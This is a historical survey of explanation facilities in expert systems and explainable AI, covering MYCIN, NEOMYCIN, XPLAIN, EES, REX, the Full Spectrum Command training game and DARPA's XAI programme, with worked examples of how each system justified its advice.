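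- Identification: the rule classifies something by its properties. A gram-negative, anaerobic rod, for example, may be *Bacteroides*.
- Cause: the rule depends on a process that links one condition to another, as the steroid and tetracycline rules do.
- World fact: the rule uses common knowledge, for example that male patients aren't pregnant.
- Domain fact: the rule follows from a medical definition. If a patient swallows a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, the patient hasn't had an adequate dose.

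To explain a rule based on an identification, a world fact or a domain fact, it's enough to state the property, fact or definition. Explaining a causal rule requires an account of the process, which medicine can't always provide. Most of MYCIN's causal rules concern complications, where doctors know which condition leads to which but can't easily spell out the physiology. The certainty factors in these rules are also hard to interpret, because they generally combine the strength of the link with a judgement about how important it is to consider the organism when choosing treatment. A student who read the 0.4 for *E. coli* in Rule 543 as only a measure of likelihood could therefore be misled.

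### Why one question came before another

In one consultation, MYCIN asked in turn about crowded living conditions, alcoholism, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, two other illnesses, removal of the spleen, and burns. Alcoholism and removal of the spleen both bear on *Diplococcus*, but MYCIN asked three other questions between them. Doctors tend to group their questions by the disease they have in mind, so a student might well have looked for a plan behind this sequence.

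MYCIN had no plan at this level. It collected every rule that could identify the organism and tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. It considered alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) only because someone had typed in the alcoholism rule earlier. A student could not learn this by asking WHY, because MYCIN always treated the question as "how is this information useful?" Its reply described the rule faithfully but did not explain the order.

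The order of conditions within a rule was usually deliberate. Rule 543 checks for meningitis before checking whether the infection is bacterial, which takes the program from the general diagnosis to the specific one. This strategy was sensible, but the rule writers recorded it only in the order of the clauses. Swapping the clauses would change how the consultation ran without changing the rule's logical meaning. MYCIN could not explain this order, so a student watching the screen couldn't tell which parts of the sequence were worth imitating.

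### NEOMYCIN's explicit strategy

In NEOMYCIN, Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's medical knowledge and wrote the diagnostic strategy down separately. Their paper *NEOMYCIN* describes the result as a psychological model of diagnosis, meant for interpreting what students do and teaching them strategy. Clancey and Letsinger also added diseases that a doctor might confuse with meningitis, since a student can't practise telling diseases apart if the program covers only one group of them.

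Much of the strategy came from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. In 1980 the researchers taped his classes and their interviews with him. Beckett told students to ask a few general questions before narrowing their focus, and to think of serious causes as well as common ones. Little of this advice mentioned a particular disease. The researchers analysed the reasoning of Beckett's best student and found that the student followed the procedure Beckett taught. Clancey presents this as proof that the approach can work but concedes that it may not suit every student.

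The strategy consisted of metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules. Randall Davis had already introduced metarules for MYCIN, but his contained medical terms. One of them, for pelvic abscesses, put rules about enterobacteriaceae before rules about gram-positive rods. Its principle was to consider common causes first, but a student reading it would have seen the names of bacteria and not the principle.

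NEOMYCIN's metarules contain no medical terms. One of them is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When the program is considering bacterial meningitis, it looks up the unusual causes in its medical knowledge, finds gram-negative rods, enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and pursues each in turn. A low white blood count is relevant to the gram-negative rods, but before asking about it, the program asks whether the patient is a compromised host, because it puts general questions before specific ones. MYCIN asked the same question, but its reason was implicit in two rules about immunosuppression and steroids.

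Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, describe how NEOMYCIN turned this strategy into explanations. NEOMYCIN had 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules for carrying them out. Whenever a task started or a metarule succeeded, the program recorded it with the hypothesis or finding involved. When the user typed WHY, the program stated the current task and the condition that had made the metarule apply. If the user typed WHY again, the program moved up to the task above, much as MYCIN had moved up through its goals.

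In the published example, Mary, a 42-year-old woman, has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks whether she has been in hospital recently, and the user types WHY. It replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into her medical history, and adds: "There are unasked general questions that can help us with the diagnosis." This strategic explanation gives the student an approach that could be used with the next patient, whatever the disease. It leaves out what a recent hospital stay would indicate about Mary. The user had to ask separately for the medical evidence behind a hypothesis.

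Other replies combined strategy with medical facts. NEOMYCIN asked about fever to determine whether Mary had an infection, because fever is strongly associated with infection. Later it asked about granulomas, small clusters of inflamed cells, because they make tuberculosis more likely. Both questions belonged to the same task, but the first came from a metarule for strong associations and the second from one for moderate evidence. The user could also request an abstract version without the details of the case.

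Clancey admits that some of NEOMYCIN's metarules for choosing questions were still in an arbitrary order, because the team had no theory of which should come first. Hasling and colleagues leave justifying the metarules and explaining their order to future work. NEOMYCIN also did little about support. Clancey's group concentrated on strategy and structure because these seemed limited enough to study thoroughly, whereas he regarded support as a "bottomless pit". NEOMYCIN could therefore explain its plan much better than MYCIN could, but it was no better at explaining what steroids do to the immune system.

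### Whether students learned

When Clancey designed GUIDON, his test of success was whether students facing new and difficult cases would look for the relevant facts and draw the right conclusions. Neither his 1986 review of the research nor the paper on strategic explanations reports such a test. The review describes trials of ODYSSEUS, a program that inferred a student's reasoning from the questions the student asked, but the "students" in those trials were altered versions of NEOMYCIN. So the finding that MYCIN's explanations taught little rests on Clancey's analysis of the rules and of particular sessions, and no measured comparison shows that NEOMYCIN's explanations taught more.

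Hasling and colleagues report in a single sentence, without numbers, that trials of the strategic explanations showed people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate the strategy. This is a problem for a system intended for teaching, because students are the people most likely to lack those concepts. Clancey's own experience was more encouraging. When Beckett gave him practice cases, Clancey often lacked the medical knowledge to carry out the procedure, but knowing the procedure let him ask sensible questions, such as what the serious causes of a disease were. However, he had been working on medical programs for five years by then.

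### Experts who cannot justify their rules

One could object that Clancey wanted the program to give explanations that experts themselves often can't give. He reports that physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or did so slowly and tentatively. If a specialist can diagnose meningitis without thinking about the immune system, a program or a student may not need to think about it either.

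He replies that experts can skip the intermediate steps because those steps rarely change from one patient to the next. The chemistry of tetracycline is the same for every child, so a doctor needn't go through it each time. The steps matter when something unusual happens. Several years earlier, a fungal meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley had appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, among patients who hadn't been to the valley. Unusual winds had carried the organism there. A rule that relied on travel to the valley would have failed, but a doctor who understood how the disease spread could work out what had happened.

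Students also need reasons to help them remember rules, but these reasons don't have to be true. Medical students learned that a low glucose level in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, but it still works as a memory aid. A tutor that stored it as support for the rule would teach students false biology, even though the rule is sound and the justification is plausible.

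Clancey wanted to store the support for the rules alongside them, for use in explanation and in unusual cases. He did not propose to replace the rules with causal reasoning, because a program that reasoned through every causal step would get stuck on those it couldn't confirm. A doctor, for example, often can't observe how an organism entered the body and works it out only after making the diagnosis.

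This answers the objection for teaching, but it leaves open where a reliable justification would come from. If experts don't reason through the steps, the justification they give when asked may be a reconstruction, and someone has to check it against medical knowledge. By 1993 Clancey had come somewhat closer to the objectors' view. He no longer saw justifications as objective proofs that a rule was correct, since people can give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. He preferred to see them as records of why a model's builders had changed it and what had been wrong with the earlier version. He also wrote that if he had thought this way in 1975, he would have started by giving MYCIN to medical students and challenging them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and to explain why.

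## XPLAIN and REX: supplying reasons that the working program lacks

The Digitalis Therapy Advisor helped doctors choose doses of digitalis, a group of heart drugs. Pauker, Silverman and Gorry built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, and William Swartout later added routines that explained its steps. Those explanations described what the program did but left out the medical reasons for it, the same gap that Clancey found in MYCIN's explanations.

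Swartout's XPLAIN generated the working program from stored medical knowledge and recorded the knowledge behind each step. A later system, REX, by Michael Wick and William Thompson, used a second program to explain conclusions, and this program could justify a conclusion with different reasoning from the working program's.

### A dose without a reason

Digitalis strengthens the heartbeat and steadies some abnormal rhythms, but a helpful dose isn't much smaller than a poisonous one. The signs of poisoning are subtle, and patients vary widely in their sensitivity to the drug. The Advisor therefore lowered the dose in advance if the patient had a condition that made digitalis more dangerous. After the patient had taken some, it prompted the doctor to enter the effects and adjusted the dose again.

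High calcium in the blood is one of those conditions. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reproduces the Advisor's description of its check for high calcium, which the program produced by translating its own code into English. If serum calcium was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium through a vein, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons for a reduction. Otherwise it set the factor to 1.

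The printout matched the code, but a doctor couldn't learn from it why calcium matters. Both calcium and digitalis raise the heart's automaticity, the tendency of parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker to set the beat. Several pacemakers working at once make a dangerous rhythm such as ventricular fibrillation more likely. The programmers needed these facts to write the calcium check, but the program could run without them. Swartout compares this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

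If a doctor typed "why?" when the Advisor asked for the calcium level, the program listed its goals. It was beginning therapy, which included checking sensitivities, and it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the printout was even more confusing. After recording that the disease was present, the program listed four actions, three of which were bookkeeping, such as removing myxedema from a list of "degradable conditions". The fourth set the factor of reduction to 0.67, and the doctor had to work out that this meant the program was about to cut the dose by a third.

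### What users asked in 1979

In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the Advisor and say aloud any question that occurred to them. He answered the questions himself and taped the sessions. The transcripts suggested three kinds of question:

- Method: one user asked how the program had calculated its "body store goal", because the figure was a little lower than expected.
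- Justification: another asked why the program wanted a temporary reduction. Swartout answered that the patient was about to have surgery, and that even surgery unrelated to the heart can increase sensitivity to digitalis.
- Wording: the program asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable. The user hesitated, because this patient's kidneys were not working normally but their condition wasn't changing. The program counted that as stable.

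The Advisor's own routines could answer questions about its methods. Swartout designed XPLAIN to answer requests for justification as well. He left confusion about wording for others to solve.

He did no formal analysis of the transcripts, so they don't show how often each kind of question came up. The users were also talking to a person, and may have asked things they would never have typed into a machine. Still, the sessions showed what people want to know when they have a particular recommendation in front of them, which the Stanford survey of physicians' attitudes could not.

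### Stored answers and translated code

The easiest way to supply a missing reason is to write it down beforehand. Programmers attach a passage of English, called canned text, to a part of the program, and the computer displays it on request. Error messages are the simplest example, and GUIDON's passage about bacteria in burns was another. Attaching two sentences about automaticity to the Advisor's calcium check would have taken a few minutes.

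Swartout has three objections to this. A programmer can change the code without updating the text, or change the text without updating the code, so the explanation may no longer match what the program does. The programmer also has to foresee every question, which is nearly impossible for a large system. And because the computer treats one passage of text much like any other, it can't shorten an explanation that the user has already seen, or point out that calcium and potassium raise the same problem.

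Translating the code, as the old Advisor did, prevents drift, because a change to the code changes the explanation too. But the translation keeps the code's structure and variable names, including the parts that only do bookkeeping. It also can't contain anything the programmer left out. Swartout says the programmer has "compiled out" the reasoning that leads from the general aim to the finished instructions.

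### XPLAIN's five parts

Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and record its reasons as it went. XPLAIN had five parts:

- The domain model held the facts of the field. For digitalis, this was a network of causes and effects, in which high calcium, for example, led to increased automaticity, and that in turn to ventricular fibrillation.
- The domain principles held methods, such as how to allow for the dangers of a drug.
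- The writer was an automatic programmer. It started with the goal "administer digitalis" and used the principles and the model to break it into smaller and smaller goals, until it reached basic operations such as multiplying two numbers.
- The refinement structure was the tree of goals that the writer left behind. The lowest level of the tree was the working program.
- The English generator answered users' questions by looking up the current step of the program in that tree.

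Swartout compares the domain model to what medical students learn in class in their first two years, and the principles to what they learn in the next two by watching experienced doctors. The model included the facts that too much digitalis can cause fibrillation and that fibrillation is dangerous, but not what to do about them. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, by contrast, combined a fact about the drug with an instruction to the doctor, so it had no separate place for the fact.

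Keeping facts and methods apart also let Swartout reuse them. Most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given a new domain model. Much of the digitalis model served both to predict poisoning and to recognise it once it had begun.

### From a general principle to a smaller dose

One of the writer's early goals was to anticipate digitalis toxicity. To break that goal down, it searched for a matching principle and found a common-sense one: if something about the patient makes a drug's harmful effects worse, the dose should be reduced.

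The principle had three parts. Its goal, "anticipate drug toxicity", indicated to the writer what the principle was for. Its domain rationale was a pattern to look for in the domain model, in which a finding and an increased level of the drug both cause the same dangerous change. Its prototype method outlined a procedure that reduces the dose if the finding exists and maintains the dose otherwise.

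"Drug", "finding" and "dangerous change" were blanks. The goal filled in the first one with "digitalis", and the writer then searched the model for ways to fill in the others. In Swartout's simplified example it found two:

| Blank in the principle | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Digitalis | Digitalis |
| Finding | Raised serum calcium | Lowered serum potassium |
| Dangerous change | Ventricular fibrillation | Ventricular fibrillation |
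| Resulting method | If calcium is raised, reduce the digitalis dose; otherwise maintain it | If potassium is lowered, reduce the digitalis dose; otherwise maintain it |

Three further tests removed unsuitable matches. The finding could not be the increased drug level itself. The writer accepted each finding only once, even if it led to several dangers. The effects of the finding and the drug also had to be at least additive, meaning that together they were at least as bad as the sum of their separate effects.

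This left the writer with two separate instructions and no rule for a patient who has both high calcium and low potassium. It might be right to reduce the dose once or twice, depending on the medicine. The writer treated this as another goal and found a principle that put the checks in sequence and passed the dose from one to the next, so two findings led to two reductions.

For that principle to apply, neither finding could cause the other, since two reductions would then count one problem twice. Their effects had to be additive, and each reduction had to multiply the dose by a constant instead of subtracting an amount. If three findings each took 0.1 off a dose of 0.25, the program would recommend a dose below zero. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.8 three times gives 0.128, and further multiplications can't make the dose negative.

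In the published run, the patient's calcium level is 13, which counts as raised because the new program's threshold is 11. Potassium and heart muscle are normal. The dose before the calcium check is 0.25 and the constant for raised calcium is 0.8, so the program reduces the dose to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

### The answer on the screen

When the new program asked for the patient's potassium level, the user could type "why?" and get the medical reason. The reply first gave the current goal, anticipating digitalis toxicity. It then explained that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity. It ended by stating that the program reduces the dose if potassium is low.

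The generator assembled this reply from the record. The opening came from the higher goal in the tree, the medical explanation from the domain rationale with its blanks filled in, and the last sentence from the completed method. If the user then asked why the program needed the calcium level, the generator gave a shorter reply that noted the similarity to potassium, because it kept track of what it had already explained.

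XPLAIN could also filter bookkeeping steps out of its explanations. Swartout could label a step in a prototype method as of interest only to programmers, and every step that the program writer generated from it carried the same label. In the published example, the program asks about an abnormal heart rhythm. A doctor who responds with "why?" is told that digitalis may cause this rhythm and that it is a highly specific sign of poisoning. With the filter off, someone maintaining the program is told instead that it records a 1 if the rhythm is present and a 0 if it is absent.

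The biggest improvement came when a user wanted a general account. When asked how it checked sensitivities, the old Advisor listed six conditions and then a calculation, without explaining what the conditions had in common or what the program would do if it found one. XPLAIN could explain that the program checked for findings that cause a dangerous change that digitalis also causes, and that it reduced the dose for each one present. It also named the findings, which were raised calcium, lowered potassium and damaged heart muscle. With that account, a doctor could ask whether a fourth condition should be on the list.

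However, XPLAIN explained why there was a reduction but not why it was that size. The causal links in the domain model had no numerical weights, so when the program needed a constant, XPLAIN prompted the developer to type one in. A doctor could see the formula and the 0.8, but the new program contained no reasoning for 0.8, just as the old one had contained none for 0.75. It also contained no reasoning for the weights of 4, 2 and 1 that it gave to highly specific, moderately specific and non-specific signs of poisoning.

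Swartout also notes that XPLAIN couldn't explain the conditions on its principles, such as whether two findings have additive effects, though this is plainly a medical question. It couldn't explain how much a piece of advice mattered either. If the program recommended at 11 p.m. waiting three hours and then giving 0.25 mg, a nurse who followed this exactly would wake the patient at 2 a.m., even though digitalis stays in the body so long that a few hours make little difference.

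### An error in the old program, and the price of finding it

Building XPLAIN exposed a mistake in the original Advisor, which had treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, as high calcium does. When Swartout tried to express this in the new system, myxedema failed the test for additive effects. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up, but doesn't increase sensitivity to it. Myxedema therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the body excretes the drug.

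The old program could print its full treatment of myxedema, including the error, but a doctor reading the printout would have seen only a number and some list-keeping. The mistake was found when Swartout had to give the reason in a form that the writer could check. This advantage of XPLAIN does not depend on how well its explanations read.

Most teams that want a dosing program don't want to build an automatic programmer first. Swartout initially worried about the extra work too, and planned to write the records of the program's development by hand. He later concluded that the hard part of both explaining a program and generating it was representing the knowledge, so a system that held enough knowledge to explain the program properly could also generate it with little extra effort. Two years earlier, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he had called this a conjecture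 and noted that automatic programming still had difficult unsolved problems.

Swartout's own results leave the matter open. XPLAIN regenerated major portions of the Advisor, but he had not yet added the routines to judge whether the drug was helping, adjust the dose in response, and model the drug's excretion. He expected this work to take plenty of programming but to meet no conceptual obstacles. Developers could save effort by writing some parts by hand, and XPLAIN could translate those parts into English as the old Advisor had, but it could not justify them. Swartout reports no trial in which doctors used the new explanations, so the case for them rests on comparing the old printouts with the new ones.

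### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where he and his colleagues extended the approach in the Explainable Expert Systems (EES) project. Cécile Paris writes in the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, that EES added a fuller record of how the program came about and a way of planning answers so that the system could handle follow-up questions.

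Her main example is the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggested improvements to programs written in Lisp. One suggestion was to replace the command "setq" with "setf". Both store a value, but setq works only for simple variables, whereas setf works for any storage location the program can refer to. A conventional expert system would have contained the rule to replace setq with setf, but not the reason for doing so.

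In EES, the program writer derived the suggestion from the goal of making a program easier to maintain. A general plan turned that goal into "apply transformations that enhance maintainability", and there the writer got stuck, because no plan matched. So it rephrased the goal, in three steps:

1. It split the transformations into those that affect a single expression and those that affect several parts of a program, since together these make up all transformations.
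2. It replaced "enhance maintainability" with the definition in the domain model, which was that the new command has a more general use than the old one.
3. It looked up the individual transformations that met this definition, and setq-to-setf was one of them.

EES found a workable plan only at that point. It recorded each rephrasing in the design history, its counterpart to XPLAIN's refinement structure, so a user could see that the advice depended on a particular definition of maintainability. Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree that setf makes a program easier to maintain, but those programmers can at least see which premise they dispute.

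EES also planned its answers. When a user asked why they should replace setq with setf, the text planner set the goal of persuading them to do it. It searched the design history for the goals the replacement served and found six, from applying that one transformation up to enhancing the program. It chose the most specific goal it could assume the user shared. This was maintainability, which the user had asked for at the start. It then explained that setq-to-setf was one of the transformations that enhance maintainability.

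A second "why?" from the user was ambiguous. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to improve maintainability, but most people would be asking why this replacement makes the program more maintainable. EES could interpret the question that way because it had stored the plan of its previous answer, including which statement was in focus. It replied with the definition and the difference between the two commands.

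The user in the example asked what the term "generalized variable" in the reply meant. EES gave a definition, and the user typed "Huh?" The planner's record showed that it had just tried a definition, so it switched to examples. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, describe the same mechanism, in which the system keeps a record of its goals, its plans and any assumptions about the user, and consults it when the user reacts. This also partly addressed the questions about wording that XPLAIN had left aside. An expert could ask for a definition to check whether the system used a term in the usual sense, though the system would not detect a mismatch by itself.

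Paris claims that EES explanations are "always guaranteed to be accurate" because the system generates them from its underlying knowledge. This is true only in the sense that an explanation will match the knowledge from which the program writer derived the program. If a developer changes that knowledge, the program writer derives a new program and the explanations change with it. But a false statement in the domain model would produce a faulty program and an equally faulty justification that agrees with it.

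The project's own systems were all demonstration-sized, so they don't show what it would cost to build a large expert system this way. Besides the Lisp advisor, they included a prototype for diagnosing faults in local computer networks, built with the computer company DEC, and one for cardiologists in intensive care, built with Cedars-Sinai Hospital in Los Angeles.

### A separate line of explanation

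Swartout saw that an accurate record couldn't supply the "white lies" that good teachers sometimes tell, simplified accounts that are wrong but prepare the student for the right one. The old Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold. In a later version, the size of the cut depended on how low the potassium was. It might be best to describe the threshold to a newcomer first. Swartout suggested that the system could keep old versions of the program for this purpose, along with a record of how they differed from the current one, so that it could later correct the simplification.

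REX went much further. *Reconstructive Explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1989) treats explanation as a problem in its own right. Wick and Thompson think a good explanation often has to reorganise the program's reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. Their explainer is a complete expert system that can solve the original problem itself.

This requires a distinction between the line of reasoning, the steps by which the working program reached its conclusion, and the line of explanation, the steps that lead a reader to that conclusion. Both research groups had discussed the distinction in a joint workshop paper in August 1988, which Paris and Swartout wrote with Wick and Thompson. For MYCIN, the two lines were the same apart from the English phrasing. XPLAIN left out some steps and added medical background, but it still drew that background from the process that had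 produced the program. In REX, the line of explanation could differ from the line of reasoning.

The three rules that MYCIN cited for its question about the "compromised host" ran backwards from effect to cause. A separate explainer could start with what steroids do to the immune system and work forward to the question. A student would learn more from that account, but MYCIN did not arrive at the question that way.

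### What a second program can hide

The myxedema error shows what can go wrong. Suppose someone had attached a separate explainer with up-to-date medical knowledge to the old Digitalis Advisor. A doctor enters a patient with myxedema and asks why the dose has gone down. The explainer finds a good medical connection. Myxedema slows the excretion of digitalis, so the drug accumulates and the patient needs a smaller dose.

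That answer is medically sound, and the doctor would probably accept it, but the Advisor had made no such calculation. It had classed myxedema as a sensitivity and multiplied the dose by 0.67. Swartout found this mistake only because XPLAIN required the reason and the program to fit together. The separate explainer would have hidden the error by giving a better reason than the program had. Its explanation would be highly plausible but not faithful, which is the risk Rudin describes for surrogate models.

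Wick and Thompson's case for a looser link depends on who is reading. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992) argues that existing explanation facilities offer little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. This is a fair criticism of the old Advisor, whose account of myxedema was useful only to a programmer. It also suggests that engineers should keep the trace for finding faults and users should get the reconstruction. But a doctor deciding whether to follow a dose recommendation has some of the engineer's interests. Knowing that a good argument for a smaller dose exists isn't enough, because the doctor may also want to know whether the program took the kidneys into account, which affects whether 0.67 is the right amount.

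In their model, the explanation still depends on the working program's line of reasoning as well as on further knowledge of the field, so the explainer has to stay consistent with at least some of what that program did. How well this guards against misleading explanations depends on what information the explainer receives. An explainer that received only the myxedema finding and the lower dose would hide the Advisor's error. If it also received the fact that the Advisor had classed myxedema with the sensitivities, it could compare this with its own knowledge and report a conflict.

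A separate explainer needn't take less work to build, either. Swartout considered a related system that would analyse a finished program and work out the principles behind it. It might explain any program, even one written without explanation in mind. But he concluded that it would need about as much knowledge as XPLAIN's domain model and principles contained, and would sometimes find several possible rationales for the same code, with no record of which was correct.

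A separate explainer also makes maintenance harder. In XPLAIN, a developer who learned that myxedema affects excretion could correct the domain model, adjust the principles if necessary and run the writer again to update both the program and its justifications. With a separate explainer, the developer has to update two bodies of knowledge. If they forget one, the explanation may stop matching the program, as happens with canned text.

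## Full Spectrum Command: explaining simulated soldiers after an exercise

Full Spectrum Command is a training game in which a US Army captain commands a company of about 120 simulated soldiers. The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California built it with the commercial game developer Quicksilver Software and delivered the final version in February 2003. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes the game and its explanation system, and cites MYCIN and Explainable Expert Systems as influences.

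In Full Spectrum Command, the player gives orders as a captain and the program decides how to carry them out, whereas a doctor using MYCIN had to decide whether to accept the program's advice. Van Lent and his co-authors worried that players would feel their orders had no effect, or would blame the software for failures caused by their own plans. An explanation had to connect what the soldiers did to what the captain had ordered.

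### Two levels of control

The missions take place in a virtual copy of an urban combat training site at Fort Benning, Georgia. Before a mission, the player assigns tasks such as "clear building" in a grid with a row for each platoon and a column for each phase. During the mission, the player sees the battle only through the company commander's eyes, listens to the radio and sends new orders.

Two programs turn these orders into movement. The Control AI handles individual soldiers' actions, such as finding a path, taking cover or returning fire. It runs inside the simulation loop, which updates the whole game at least 30 times a second. The Control AI, graphics and physics therefore share at most about 33 milliseconds per update.

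The Command AI handles fire teams, squads and platoons. It runs separately from the loop, so it can take longer to work out tactics. When a platoon has to clear a building, the Command AI splits the task into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, and splits the platoon to match. It then divides the assault into floors and the floors into rooms, and assigns a four-soldier fire team to each room. Finally, it gives each soldier a position to move to. The Command AI has therefore subdivided the captain's order four times before a soldier moves, and the soldier may also be reacting to enemy fire.

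### Why the explanations came afterwards

The Army already held after-action reviews, in which the participants in an exercise discuss what happened, why, and how to do better. The people who played the opposing force also take part and describe how they reacted to the trainees' moves. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) point out in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* that military simulators could replay events and count casualties, but the simulated soldiers couldn't explain their actions.

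Full Spectrum Command let players question simulated soldiers during a replay of the mission. The player could pause, rewind and move a camera freely around the battlefield, then click on a soldier and ask a question. Waiting until the mission was over suited the exercise, because a captain who could stop a firefight to question any soldier would have had less practice at working out the situation from radio reports and what was in sight.

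An earlier system, Debrief, had used the same idea for simulated fighter pilots. It recalled a pilot's situation at a given moment, changed one fact at a time and reran the decision to find out which facts had affected it. Full Spectrum Command borrowed Debrief's method of recording events but did not rerun decisions, so it could report what a platoon was doing but not what it would have done in other circumstances.

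### From the log to an answer

During a mission, the game logged five types of event: a shot, the creation of a unit, a change to a unit, the assignment of a task, and a change in a task's status. A mission of 30 minutes to two hours produced thousands or tens of thousands of records. At the start of the review, the explanation system read them all and marked a timeline with the important moments, such as casualties, first contact with the enemy, and the start and end of each platoon's tasks.

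Suppose the captain wants to know what 2nd platoon was doing at one of those moments. The captain moves the replay to it, clicks on a soldier and selects "What is the platoon's mission?" from the menu. The relevant entries would look roughly like this, with invented task numbers:

| Task | Description | Assigned to | Parent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear building | 2nd platoon | none |
| 2 | Secure building perimeter | 1st squad | 1 |
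| 3 | Assault building | 2nd squad | 1 |

The system follows the log as the replay moves, so it has the current state of every unit and task. It finds the platoon's main task and its subtasks, then inserts their names into an English sentence template. The reply is that 2nd platoon's mission is to clear the building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building. If the captain asks about the mission's status instead, the reply might be that 1st squad is securing the perimeter and 2nd squad is waiting. A captain who thought 2nd squad had ignored the order would learn that its part of the task hadn't started.

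The menu had three more questions, about how the platoon was organised, how many of its soldiers were dead or wounded, and how much ammunition was left. A fixed menu avoided MYCIN's trouble with typed English and guaranteed that the system could answer every question it offered.

Earlier versions also answered questions about squads and fire teams. The developers removed this feature partly to keep captains focused on their platoons, and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that didn't follow Army doctrine. This made sense for trainees, who might have learned the wrong tactics, but someone checking the simulation would want those answers. Core and colleagues give the example of a simulated rifleman who never checks the rules of engagement before firing. An observer could watch many runs before the rifleman fired when the rules forbade it, but asking about any single shot could reveal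 the fault.

The system could not answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" The stored task specified the order of the steps but, much like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, did not include the reason for it. Van Lent and colleagues favoured a remedy close to Swartout's, in which a planner would derive the soldiers' behaviour from basic military principles.

The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003. Of the soldiers who used it in a course for infantry captains, 60 percent thought it had high training value and 18 percent thought it had little or none. The evaluation did not test the explanations, so these figures don't show whether captains learned anything from questioning the simulated soldiers.

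The 2004 paper is often credited with introducing the term "explainable AI". Core and colleagues write that van Lent and his co-authors coined it, but van Lent also co-wrote that later paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. In the 2004 paper, van Lent and his co-authors use the term but don't claim to have invented it. The term may well have been new, though it was similar to the earlier "Explainable Expert Systems".

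### An explainer for more than one simulation

The same institute then tried to build an explainer that would work with simulations it hadn't designed. *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, by Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, describes two problems they found when they went back to Full Spectrum Command's log. In one case, the game created a task and updated it four times within 0.002 seconds, only to fill in the task's details. An explainer that took the log literally would have reported that the soldier kept changing his mind. The game also recorded events rather than regular snapshots, so the log usually couldn't show where a soldier was between two events.

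In the new design, the explainer copied a simulation's behaviours and logs into its own database. Separate components managed the conversation, retrieved the facts and wrote the English, and they exchanged standard messages with whatever screen the simulation used. Developers connecting a new simulation still had to write the code to import its data, specify the questions and extend the sentence templates. Core and colleagues describe three ways to import the behaviours:

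- If the simulation stored each action's goals, preconditions and effects, the explainer could import them automatically.
- If it used if-then rules, a person first had to label the parts of each rule, because a condition might be a real precondition, a reason to abort or mere bookkeeping.
- If it used ordinary program code, an expert had to write a second description by hand and update it whenever the code changed.

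The researchers first connected the explainer to OneSAF, an Army combat simulation, and then to Virtual Humans, a negotiation exercise. In Virtual Humans, the student plays a captain who must persuade a doctor to move his clinic away from a planned attack without revealing the plan. In the sample session, the student reveals it and the doctor ends the conversation. During the review, the student asks the doctor why the negotiation failed, and he replies that he no longer trusted the captain. By asking further questions, the student learns that the doctor's sense of shared goals had fallen because the captain was committed to something the doctor opposed.

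The explainer could give these reasons because the simulation modelled trust, which depended on familiarity, credibility and shared goals. But its developers had written the English paraphrases linked to individual rules, so part of the answer was canned text. As with XPLAIN, preparing the explanations exposed mistakes in the original program, this time in the doctor's model of physical actions.

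OneSAF's soldiers could explain much less. Before a fire team enters a room, one soldier throws in a grenade to suppress enemy fire. The simulation stored the throw as a step in a procedure, without its purpose, so the explainer couldn't answer "Why did you throw a grenade into the room?" or suggest another way to suppress the fire. Other decisions, such as who would enter first, were written in Java code that the explainer couldn't interpret. Gomboc and colleagues list no "why" questions among those their system could answer for OneSAF and Full Spectrum Command.

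Better logging would not have solved every problem. Neither simulation recorded how it planned a soldier's route, but even a complete and accurate record would have been of little use to a trainee, because both used a search algorithm that works nothing like a person judging the terrain.

### DARPA's programme for learned systems

In all these simulations, a programmer wrote and named the tasks. A learned agent may have no such tasks. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to collect more reward. If a neural network chooses the actions, a log can record every move without containing a task such as "secure building perimeter".

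DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, addressed this problem. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe two areas of work. In data analysis, a system picks out items in large collections of images, video or text, and an intelligence analyst decides which ones to report or pursue. In autonomy, a system learns to carry out missions, for example with a simulated drone, and an operator decides which tasks to give it in future. Of the 11 development teams, five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and Clancey co-wrote one of the essays that set out its methods.

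Each development team had to produce an explainable model, which supplied reasons, and an explanation interface, which presented them to a user with a task to do. For example, one team working on questions about images matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its interface could then explain that an object was a bicycle because it had both, and show which parts of the image had influenced the answer.

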